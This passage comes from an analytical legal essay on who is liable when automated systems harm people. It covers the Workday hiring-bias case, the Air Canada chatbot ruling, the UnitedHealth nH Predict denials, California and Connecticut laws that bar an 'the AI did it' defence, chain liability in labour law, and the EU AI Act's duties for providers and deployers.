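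Workday also argued that the collective had no members, because its software did not recommend anyone. Lin replied that the plaintiffs' theory covered any participation in the decision, not only automatic rejection. But she applied a lenient standard, asking whether the plaintiffs had made substantial allegations of a common policy and leaving the evidence for a stricter review later.

Commentators often give the size of the dispute as 1.1 billion applications. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says Workday stated that its software was used to reject that many. In its brief, Workday said the rejection figure followed from Mobley's own allegations, and said separately that its customers had received more than 1.1 billion applications between 2020 and 2024. Both figures count applications rather than people, and neither shows how many applicants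 were over forty or received a score from an AI feature.

In July 2025 Lin added HiredScore, which Workday had acquired in 2024, to the collective, although Workday had argued that HiredScore's features were a separate product built on separate technology. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reported that Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that used those features. According to Chang, Workday could leave out a customer only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen candidates.

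Workday says that all customers of its main recruiting product buy the same "off the shelf" software, as they would Microsoft Word, which suggests a common practice. But it also calls the product highly configurable, which suggests many different practices.

Clients of the same vendor don't always use the same decision rule. A collective claim would be difficult against a vendor like pymetrics, which trained separate models for its clients, because most of the models might not be discriminatory. Such a claim would be much easier if the vendor had scored everybody with one unchanged model. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, but Workday denies using it.

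Suing together also makes a claim affordable. A statistical expert may cost more than a single applicant lost, but thousands of applicants can share the cost.

### Evidence divided between the vendor and its customers

To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to connect applicants' ages, races and disabilities with their scores and with what happened to their applications. They also need to know how the software works, and one company may not have all of this information.

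On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. A party to a lawsuit must produce documents it possesses or controls. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of their content. The contract allows Workday to produce a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler found that this did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand.

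The plaintiffs could instead subpoena the data from each customer. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that some customers responded by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to resolve the problem. Temp workers can also be sent back and forth between companies, but these plaintiffs had difficulty getting the records even with lawyers, subpoenas and a judge.

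Beeler also let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests. Communications with a lawyer to get legal advice are generally privileged, and Workday said its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday had stated in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias. Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege.

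A vendor can therefore reassure customers that it tests its software while keeping the results from people who say the software harmed them. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. The privilege can also help applicants, because a vendor that feared disclosure might not test at all, but they benefit from a secret test only if the vendor acts on the results.

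The plaintiffs did win access to reports on the makeup of Workday's own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools in its hiring, so Beeler thought the reports might show whether the company knew about possible disparities. The reports cannot replace customer data, because the people a company employs may differ greatly from those it rejected.

Divided custody is only part of the problem. In January 2026, one week before their motion for class certification was due, the plaintiffs asked for six more months to prepare. They blamed late and incomplete production by Workday, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin put much of the blame on their lawyers, saying the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel."

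### Workday's November 2026 filings

Since 2023, three more named plaintiffs have joined Mobley, and the claims now include sex discrimination. HR Dive reports that one of the new plaintiffs alleges the tools penalize signs of illness, such as medical leave and gaps in employment. In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, called the case "far from a final merits decision."

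The plaintiffs have asked Lin to approve nationwide classes for applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the existing age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge."

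Workday argues that recruiters and managers at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court would have to determine job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. This objection is strongest against Chang's approach to recommendations, which depends on how each employer's recruiters behaved. It is weaker if the plaintiffs can show that a feature lowered older applicants' scores for every employer, because that part of the question would not vary by employer. Even then, they might have to prove separately which employers relied on the scores.

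Workday also says that the three disputed features came from two companies, used different training data and worked only when a customer switched them on. It says that for most of the people who joined the collective, there is no evidence that any of the features scored them. If Workday is right, many of them may not belong in the case, although others still could.

The company also points to applicants' declarations, which report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. This undercuts any assumption that a rejection through Workday's platform must have come from its AI. It does not show that the features are harmless, because most applications to most employers end that way anyway. A better test would compare how often similarly qualified older and younger applicants advanced at each group of employers.

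The plaintiffs' expert has not made that comparison for age. Workday argues that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin has not ruled on these arguments. The dispute over customers' data may help explain why the ages are missing, but the plaintiffs still carry the burden of proof.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, and many would probably give up. If she keeps it together, the plaintiffs will still have to prove that the software disadvantaged older applicants and that Workday was acting as the employers' agent.

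## Holding the deployer liable for what its AI decides

Derek Mobley sued the vendor and none of the employers that rejected him, but most people harmed by an automated decision will turn first to the business they dealt with, such as an airline or a health insurer. That business's liability as the deployer depends on how far the law holds a firm responsible for acts its own managers did not commit.

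### Employees, contractors and the exceptions

A firm is vicariously liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If a hotel's porter carelessly drops a suitcase on a guest's foot, the hotel owes the guest damages. If the porter works for an independent contractor, the hotel usually owes nothing, because it did not control how the contractor did the work. The guest can then sue only the porter and the contractor, which may have little money.

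Courts have made exceptions to the contractor rule for non-delegable duties, which a firm still owes after hiring someone else to do the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the Supreme Court of California held a driver liable for a crash caused by failed brakes, although a mechanic had overhauled them three months earlier and the driver had no reason to suspect a fault.

A firm is also liable for negligent selection if it hires a contractor that a reasonable check would have shown to be incompetent. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, it can be liable if it leads people to believe that the contractor acts on its behalf. For example, a hospital may be liable for the mistakes of an emergency doctor supplied by an outside company if patients reasonably assume that she works for the hospital.

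Courts applying these rules have held some franchisors liable and not others. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), a young worker said that a supervisor at a franchisee's restaurant had sexually harassed her. Domino's had detailed standards for making and delivering pizza, but the franchisee hired and disciplined the staff, and California's highest court held that Domino's was not vicariously liable.

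In *Miller v. McDonald's* (1997), a customer in Oregon bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac. A franchisee ran the restaurant, but an appeals court let the claim against McDonald's go to a jury. McDonald's set precise methods for handling food, and its signs and uniforms could lead a customer to think it ran the restaurant. The franchisor was therefore more exposed to liability where its standards governed the activity that caused the harm. A worker would have found it harder to rely on the signs and uniforms, because she knew that the franchisee paid her.

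### Where software fits

None of these categories was designed for software, and the choice between them changes what a claimant has to prove.

| If the law treats the software as | The deployer is liable if | Its likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| Its tool | It was careless in choosing, configuring or checking the software | It took reasonable care |
| Its employee | The software did something that would be a wrong if an employee did it | The act fell outside the software's job |
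| A contractor's service | It chose the vendor carelessly, or its duty was non-delegable | It chose a competent vendor |

Suppose a clinic uses software to decide which callers need urgent treatment. It tests the software before buying it and reviews its decisions every month. The software tells a caller with obvious signs of a stroke to wait a week. A nurse who did that would probably have been negligent, and the clinic would owe damages no matter how well it had trained her. If the law treats the software as only a tool, the clinic can reply that it did everything a reasonable clinic would do. The caller might then have no claim except against the vendor.

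A non-delegable duty would remove this difference without requiring a court to decide what software is, because the clinic would owe proper advice regardless of who or what gave it. Some existing law works similarly. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids an employer from taking part in a contractual arrangement that has the effect of discriminating against its disabled applicants. A company that delegates work it has promised to a customer also generally remains bound by the promise.

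Negligent selection applies easily to a firm that buys a hiring tool without asking whether anyone has tested it, though an applicant would need evidence of what the firm asked. Apparent authority fits a chatbot that a vendor runs under its client's name, but it is little help to a rejected applicant. She already knows that the employer turned her down, and she did not rely on any belief about who had read her résumé.

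### Diamantis's employed algorithms

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks existing rules leave a serious gap in corporate liability. His article *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) explains that the law has long defined corporate misconduct through employee misconduct. A bank discriminates, for example, when its loan officer refuses borrowers because of their race. But if a program makes the same refusals and no employee intended them or was careless, there may be no wrongful act to attribute to the bank. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Diamantis describes this as a problem about action, because liability requires an injurious act and algorithms, not being people, cannot act.

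*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) extends to software the reasons for holding a corporation liable for its employees. The corporation controls and benefits from what its employees do, and it is in the best position to correct them. Under the proposal, a corporation "employs" an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as if a human employee had caused it. The proposal covers crimes as well as civil wrongs. It concerns only liability, so the algorithm would not acquire an employee's rights.

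The clinic would probably meet this test if it could adjust the software's rules and switch the software off. The employer that rejected the woman's résumé overnight is a harder case. It benefits from cheap screening, but a vendor wrote the scoring rules and may not let the employer see them. The vendor also benefits, and it has more control. If the law can treat both companies as the algorithm's employers, the joint-employer dispute over how much control is enough will arise again. If only one company can count, the one that rejected the woman may again avoid liability by leaving more of the decision to the vendor.

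Another difficulty is deciding when software has done wrong. Suppose a clinic's nurses miss 10 strokes in every 1,000, and three of those misses are careless. New software misses only four, but any competent nurse would have caught all four. If courts judge each mistake as they would judge a nurse's, the clinic will face four good claims instead of three, even though the software misses six fewer strokes. If they judge the software by its overall record, the four patients with obvious symptoms may receive no compensation. Intentional discrimination and most crimes are even harder to judge because they depend on a state of mind, and it is unclear what would count as one in a program.

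Treating software as an employee could help some defendants by giving them the "frolic" defense, which DeMott says users of a malfunctioning program cannot raise. For example, a company whose chatbot offered a customer an absurd discount could argue that granting discounts was not part of the chatbot's job.

Diamantis also says that some corporations have discovered the loophole and are rapidly automating to limit their liability. That motive is hard to separate from ordinary cost-cutting. Prassl's *What if your boss was an algorithm?* quotes the labor law scholar Cynthia Estlund, who calls automation an "entirely lawful" way to avoid the costs of employing people. A firm that replaces its loan officers with AI saves their salaries whether or not it reduces its legal risk.

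Diamantis's later essay, *Vicarious Liability for AI*, sets out criteria for any such model, including that it produce good outcomes, have a realistic chance of being adopted and encourage explainable software. He found that most available models fail to meet them.

### The view that users are already liable

Those who regard software as a tool can reply that the gap is small. A firm that sets up a program to accept orders is bound by the orders it accepts, and the law doesn't have to treat the program as an employee to reach that result. Careless use of software can also already lead to liability. A California Legislature bill analysis (2025) notes that state law makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. An applicant with a disparate impact claim does not have to prove that any employee intended to discriminate.

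This reply works well for contracts and for much of discrimination law. It does not help the caller with the stroke, whose clinic took care, or a borrower who must prove intent when no human had any. *The Extended Corporate Mind* warns that corporations will become "increasingly immune" as they automate. That seems too broad, since they would escape liability mainly when the claim requires fault or intent and the people involved with the software had neither.

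### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice, but the airline's staff decided to refuse the refund, so the case might only seem to be an attempt to use this gap. Moffatt was booking flights from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the airline issued his ticket, but it also linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

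The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for itself, and also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected both arguments in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, of which C$651 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

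The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so it did not need to rely on vicarious liability. The case therefore supports the view that existing law can handle a careless user of software, but it is a weak precedent because the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts.

### UnitedHealth and the length of a patient's stay

UnitedHealth's defense is nearly the opposite of Air Canada's. It denies that its software made the disputed decisions at all.

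The software, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth bought. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the software compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

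Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the government's health insurance for older people, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then denied further coverage. According to Potter, his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that the plan did not cover the services he received after the denial, but denies liability.

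Lokken's estate and other patients or their representatives sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors. A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, told Becker's Hospital Review that "qualified physicians" decide what care is medically necessary, and that nH Predict helps providers and caregivers plan a patient's recovery (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a separate suit and gives the same defense. In its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), Humana says that its physician medical directors made every denial individually.

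Both sides could be partly right, because a doctor can sign a denial that the software has in effect already decided. Potter reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day projection, 1 percent is about five hours. If managers enforced the target for each patient, doctors had little room to depart from the projection.

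The plaintiffs allege that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and it would remain unknown how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90 percent cannot be taken as the tool's error rate. Potter also reports that across all Medicare Advantage insurers, more than 80 percent of appealed prior authorization denials were overturned in 2023.

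A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth's services and software together, so the increase does not show what effect the software had on its own.

The court has not decided who made the denials. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The patients therefore have to prove that UnitedHealth promised a human decision and did not provide one, rather than that using an algorithm was negligent.

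This approach is promising for other people harmed by automated decisions, but it depends on what the deployer promised. An insurer could avoid such a claim in future by rewriting its coverage documents, at least where no other law requires a doctor to decide. Job applicants rarely have a contract with the employer.

The court also hasn't settled how to measure the patients' losses. According to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one measure is the extra amount patients paid for insurance that was worth less than UnitedHealth had promised. In response, the company wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which bars lawsuits that challenge prices a regulator has approved. A magistrate judge let it add that defense on September 1, 2026, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

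UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) stated that nobody had been deposed as of August. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for requesting class certification and a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on September 18, so these dates may have changed. So far, the patients and their families have borne the cost of the disputed care.

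### Laws against blaming the AI

California and Connecticut have passed laws aimed at the kind of defense Air Canada raised. California's AB 316 provides that "it shall not be a defense" that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the law as a response to dangers such as chatbots coaxing children into self-harm.

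Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor signed on May 27, 2026, is narrower. It amends the state's anti-discrimination law so that an employer's use of automated decision technology is "not a defense to a complaint alleging a discriminatory practice," as quoted by the law firm Proskauer.

| | California AB 316 | Connecticut SB 5 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026 |
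| Type of case | Civil claims for harm allegedly caused by AI | Complaints of employment discrimination |
| Who cannot use the defense | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Employers |
| Technology | Systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs | Tools that are a substantial factor in an employment decision |
| Evidence of bias testing | Not mentioned | A court or the state's human rights commission may consider it |

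California's definition of AI, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, does not require a system to generate text or images. A tool like naviHealth would therefore not fall outside the statute just because it is, as Optum told Becker's, "not generative AI." A program that applies a fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone unwilling to relocate, probably would fall outside it, because the program infers nothing. Connecticut excludes spreadsheets, word processors and systems that an employer uses only incidentally in making a decision.

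AB 316 bars a deployer from blaming the software itself, a ban that Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls "narrow but targeted." The law leaves every other defense in place. A defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, and can point to the "comparative fault of any other person or entity," including the software's vendor.

That can still leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose a shop's delivery robot injures a pedestrian, who has $60,000 in medical bills and $40,000 in damages for pain. A jury finds the shop 30 percent at fault and the robot's bankrupt maker 70 percent. In California, defendants who share fault for an injury are each responsible for all the financial losses but only for their own share of damages such as pain. The shop would pay $60,000 plus 30 percent of $40,000, for a total of $72,000, and the pedestrian would not recover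 the other $28,000. If the shop's duty were non-delegable, California courts would generally hold it liable for the maker's share too, and it would pay the full $100,000. AB 316 does not specify which rule applies.

The Connecticut law also gives employers a reason to test their software. The court or commission may consider "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts," including the quality, scope and date of the tests and what the employer did about the results. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* notes that this is not a formal safe harbor, so an employer that tested its software can still lose. A recent test of the actual tool on applicants for similar jobs should count for more than a vendor's general assurance. Ignoring a disparity that a test revealed could make the employer's position worse.

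The provision may also lead employers to disclose some test results. In *Mobley*, Workday kept its results secret because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice. A party that relies on privileged material in its defense usually gives up the privilege over it. A Connecticut employer that wants credit for a test will therefore probably have to show it to the applicant.

The two laws may not change many outcomes, because courts were already unlikely to accept the excuse they bar. Air Canada lost without any such statute, and using a computer never excused an employer's discrimination. But the laws spare claimants from having to argue the point, and they discourage companies from using the excuse to turn away people who complain without a lawyer.

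### What claimants still have to prove

Even where the law bars a defendant from blaming its AI, the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant was at fault. In a California negligence case, the caller with the stroke would have to show that the clinic had been careless, and the clinic could cite its tests and monthly reviews in its defense. In Connecticut, a rejected applicant would have to show discrimination.

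Both statutes also leave causation open, as UnitedHealth's defense shows. Their wording would not stop an insurer from arguing that its doctors made every decision, because that argument does not blame the AI. The patients must prove that the software's estimate determined the denials the doctors signed. These laws could even encourage firms to add a hurried human reviewer, so that they can still argue that a person made the decision.

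Claimants need records to answer that defense, but neither no-defense rule gives them any. In the UnitedHealth case, the patients got a broad order for documents only in March 2026, 28 months after they sued. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, how much UnitedHealth expected to save, and whether the tool was designed to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers the pay, evaluation and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care, and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board.

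UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules, which the judge considered irrelevant to a contract claim. That may not hurt these patients much, because they need to know how staff used the estimates, and an email telling a coordinator to match the projected discharge date would be better evidence of that than the code. Withholding the same material would do more harm to an applicant who claims that a scoring rule penalizes older people and has no other way to test the rule.

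Prassl distinguishes this from older disputes about employers' responsibility, where sham contracts and layers of companies created legal obstacles that courts could in principle remove. He argues that when software spreads a decision across data, models and people, finding who is responsible is as much a technical problem as a legal one. The UnitedHealth case has elements of both. The company said that thousands of medical directors and care coordinators had been involved in issuing the notices that ended coverage, so even full access to the software would not show how each of them used it.

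Connecticut will require employers to give applicants a little more information from October 2027. Before an automated tool contributes to a decision about them, the employer must name the product and describe the personal data the tool uses and how it assesses them. The employer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant so. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these notice rules. The woman whose résumé failed overnight would at least learn which product had scored her, but the employer would not have to tell her why she failed.

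## Laws that make several firms in a chain answerable

A rejected applicant who sues for discrimination has to prove it, but some labor laws require less proof from the person harmed. Under chain liability, a firm is liable for violations by other firms in its supply or contracting chain, whether or not it controlled them. In California, a garment worker whose workshop underpays her can claim the unpaid wages from the clothing brand. She has to show that she worked on the brand's clothes and did not get her full wages, but not that the brand supervised her or knew about the underpayment.

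### Rules for wages and road freight

California, the US Congress and Australia have adopted rules that make firms other than the direct employer answerable, although the Australian rules still include some test of fault.

| Law | Who must answer | Trigger | Main defenses or exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California client-employer law (2015) | A business that uses a labor contractor's workers for its regular work on its own premises | The contractor fails to pay wages or to carry workers' compensation insurance | The business has fewer than 25 workers, or uses five or fewer contract workers at a time |
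| California garment law (1999, widened in 2022) | Garment makers, contractors and brands that commission clothes | A contractor underpays garment workers | None based on care or ignorance |
| US "hot goods" ban (1938) | Anyone who ships or sells the goods | The workers who made them did not get the minimum wage or overtime | The buyer acted in good faith, had the producer's written assurance and had no notice of a violation |
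| Australian franchisor law (2017) | A franchisor with significant influence or control over the franchisee's affairs | The franchisee breaks workplace law, and the franchisor knew or should have known that it would | The franchisor took reasonable steps to prevent it |
| Australian road-freight law (current duty since 2018) | Operators, schedulers, loaders, senders, receivers and others | A firm fails to make its own transport activities safe | The firm did what was reasonably practicable |

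The client-employer law would have simplified a wage claim at Browning-Ferris's recycling plant in Milpitas. The staffing agency's workers sorted waste on the company's premises as part of its regular business. If the agency had failed to pay them, the company would have shared liability for their wages, however little it supervised them. The law would not, however, have required the company to bargain with their union.

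In 2018 California's Labor Commissioner used the law to cite the Cheesecake Factory and its cleaning contractors for $4.57 million owed to 559 janitors. The case settled for $1 million, less than a quarter of the original claim. The Cheesecake Factory, which did not employ the janitors, paid $750,000 of the settlement.

California's 1999 garment law made manufacturers guarantee their contractors' wages, but brands that ordered through intermediaries could argue that they were not manufacturers. Since 2022, anyone who commissions garments has had to guarantee the wages of the workers who make them, no matter how many contractors are in between. A federal survey of sewing contractors in Southern California in 2022 found wage violations in 80 percent of cases. The narrower guarantee had not ended underpayment after two decades, but the survey was too early to show the effect of the wider one.

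The hot goods ban applies to the goods themselves, so it can bind a company that had no part in making them. In *Citicorp Industrial Credit v. Brock* (1987), a lender had taken over the inventory of a failed clothing maker that owed its workers wages. The US Supreme Court held that the ban applied to the lender, which could sell the clothes if it made sure the workers were paid.

The labor law scholar Guy Davidov, in *Indirect Employment*, explains that the ban can oblige buyers to check whether their suppliers obey wage law. But workers cannot enforce it themselves, so it depends on the government's willingness to seek injunctions, and he thinks its effect has been quite limited. Government action can still put severe pressure on firms. In 2012 the Labor Department threatened to block Oregon growers from shipping their blueberries, and several quickly signed agreements and paid to save the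 fruit. A federal court later set aside two of the agreements because the growers had signed under duress.

Australia passed its franchisor law after journalists exposed widespread underpayment at 7-Eleven stores. To be liable, a franchisor must have influence over the franchisee's business, but it does not need control over the workers. The employees in *Salazar v. McDonald's* could not show such control. A worker can seek compensation from the franchisor, which can then recover the money from the franchisee. The franchisor can also cite its supervision of the franchisee as a defense, whereas under American joint-employer tests supervision can be evidence against the firm. Enforcement has been slow, and the first penalty appears to be the A$1.44 million imposed in 2024 on the company behind the 85°C café chain.

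Under the road-freight law known as the chain of responsibility, each firm has its own safety duty. A supermarket that offers a delivery slot a driver can reach only by skipping a rest break may have broken the law even if nobody crashes, and the trucking company's own breach is not a defense. After a truck killed four police officers in Melbourne in 2020, a court fined its operator, Connect Logistics, A$2.31 million over its management of driver fatigue. That case does not show whether prosecutors will pursue customers whose deadlines tire drivers. Accident totals cannot show how well the law works, because roads and vehicles changed over the same years.

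### Israel's guarantee for cleaners and guards

Companies can move quickly to an arrangement that a new law does not cover, as they did in Israel. Davidov reports that temp agencies employed 5.8 percent of Israeli employees in 2000, most of them for long periods. A rule that took effect in 2008 made a temp the client's own employee after nine months, and by 2012 the share had fallen to about 1.6 percent. But most of the jobs did not become direct employment. Employers instead hired subcontractors, which the agency rule did not cover.

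A 2011 law covers subcontractors in cleaning, security and workplace catering. If a contractor underpays a worker and ignores her demand for the money, she can sue the client for it. The client owes the money as a guarantor, not as an employer. The client must also take reasonable steps to prevent violations, including setting up a complaints procedure and telling the workers about it. If it doesn't, the worker can sue the client without first demanding the money from the contractor.

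The client can avoid liability by hiring a certified "wage-checker" to inspect the contractor's pay periodically and acting quickly on any violation. But it is automatically liable if it signs a "losing contract," one that pays the contractor too little per hour to cover the minimum wage, the other mandatory costs of employment and a small profit.

Before 2011, Israeli clients avoided asking about a contractor's workers because they feared a court would treat their interest as a sign of employment. The new law requires them to take an interest, so Davidov expects that courts will no longer treat it as such a sign. But he also thinks the law makes it harder for a cleaner to argue that the client employs her and owes her the better terms its own staff get, because the law accepts that the contractor is the real employer.

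Pay rose mainly because unions pressed the largest client, the government. After a five-day general strike in February 2012, it agreed to pay contractors enough to cover wages 8 percent above the minimum, along with better pensions and other benefits. Legislation extended those terms to the whole public sector in 2013, and collective agreements brought similar terms to private employers. Contractors had little reason to object, because clients paid them their costs plus a margin.

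### Davidov's case for a limited guarantee

Davidov would treat a lead company as a full employer if the contractor is a sham, or as a joint employer if the two companies really share an employer's role. He argues for a guarantee in the remaining cases, where the contractor runs its own workforce. A company that buys clothes from a distant factory cannot reasonably answer for every dismissal there, but it might guarantee the workers' basic wages.

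He rejects the simplest argument for such a guarantee, that the lead company could prevent the violation cheaply. A rich person could also protect many strangers from harm, and the law does not make her pay whenever she fails to. Nor is it wrong in itself to profit from outsourcing. Something has to connect the company to the workers, and Davidov finds a strong enough connection in three situations:

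- The company signs a losing contract. If lawful employment costs $11 an hour and the client pays $9, the contractor will probably take the difference from its workers. The client helped cause the violation and profits from it.
- The work takes place on the company's premises. Cleaners and guards belong to the same workplace community as its staff, and the company can see how the contractor treats them. Davidov suggests a presumption of liability, or strict liability in industries such as cleaning.
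- The company puts its brand on the work, as franchisors and clothing companies do. The brand suggests that the company has some control over conditions, so the law should presume that it is liable unless it proves that it gave no such impression or could not have prevented the harm.

The argument based on brands is the weakest. The law usually considers an impression only if somebody relied on it, and Davidov concedes that workers with few alternatives rarely choose a job because of the brand. He therefore uses the brand to support liability alongside the company's ability to prevent the violation. A company could weaken that support by telling workers in advance that it has no control over their working conditions, though this might embarrass it publicly.

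A firm that buys human review of AI-mediated decisions could also enter a losing contract. Suppose an insurer pays a contractor 50 cents for each denial a reviewer checks. If careful checking takes five minutes and the reviewer earns $15 an hour, her time alone costs $1.25. The insurer should know that nobody can read the files properly at that price. A buyer cannot similarly infer from a low price that software must be unlawful.

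### What chain liability could cost

The main objection is that a lead company facing this liability would have to monitor its contractors, pay for their violations or do more of the work itself. Davidov answers that a company that does not pay for the harm done in making its products already makes inefficient choices, because its costs look lower than they are. He also limits his proposal to certain situations. One is the losing contract, where he sees no efficiency to protect because the contract only moves money from workers to the client. For work on the client's premises, he accepts that the objection has merit, because a university may have good reasons to let a specialist do its cleaning.

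Small contractors could suffer even if they obey the law. A clothing brand that buys from 40 workshops and inspects each one for $5,000 a year would spend $200,000 annually. If it moved all the work to ten of the larger ones, it might spend $50,000, and 30 owners would lose a customer. Large contractors are also better able to reimburse the brand if something goes wrong. The thresholds in California's client-employer law protect small clients, but the law has no similar protection for small contractors.

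A different objection applies particularly to AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that placing the full burden on one company makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. It proposes that the firm using the AI should remain primarily responsible and that its suppliers should answer according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This seems fair to the companies, but an injured person may be unable to show what each of them knew. A guarantor that pays her can still seek the money from the supplier at fault, and bears the loss only if it cannot identify that supplier or the supplier cannot pay.

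### What is in force for AI

Few of the comparable rules for AI were operating in early December 2026.

| Law | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some parts apply, but the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| New EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 |
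| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts on January 1, 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | The deadline for national laws passed on December 2, 2026 |

### The EU AI Act's separate duties

The European Union's AI Act already bans some practices and regulates the developers of general-purpose models. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, for hiring and the Act's other listed uses, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

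The Act calls the company that develops a system, or sells it under its own name, the provider. A vendor of hiring systems will have to manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell there, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The employer, which the Act calls the deployer, will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system.

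A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general office chatbot to rank résumés would meet the third condition. The rule partly resembles Davidov's argument about brands, because a company that presents a product as its own must answer for it.

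Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier then stops being the provider of that system. It must give the new provider documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and allow access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could put such a term in its standard conditions, and an employer that ignored it would have a provider's duties without the supplier's help in meeting them. The employer might still get the general documentation that the Act requires from model developers.

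The amendments make it easier for employers to test for bias, but they do not require anyone to do so. They let deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as applicants' race or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct discrimination.

Another provision may delay the Act's effect beyond 2027. A vendor that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Vendors that often change their models may soon lose this exemption, but it gives them a reason to postpone a major redesign, even one that would make the product fairer.

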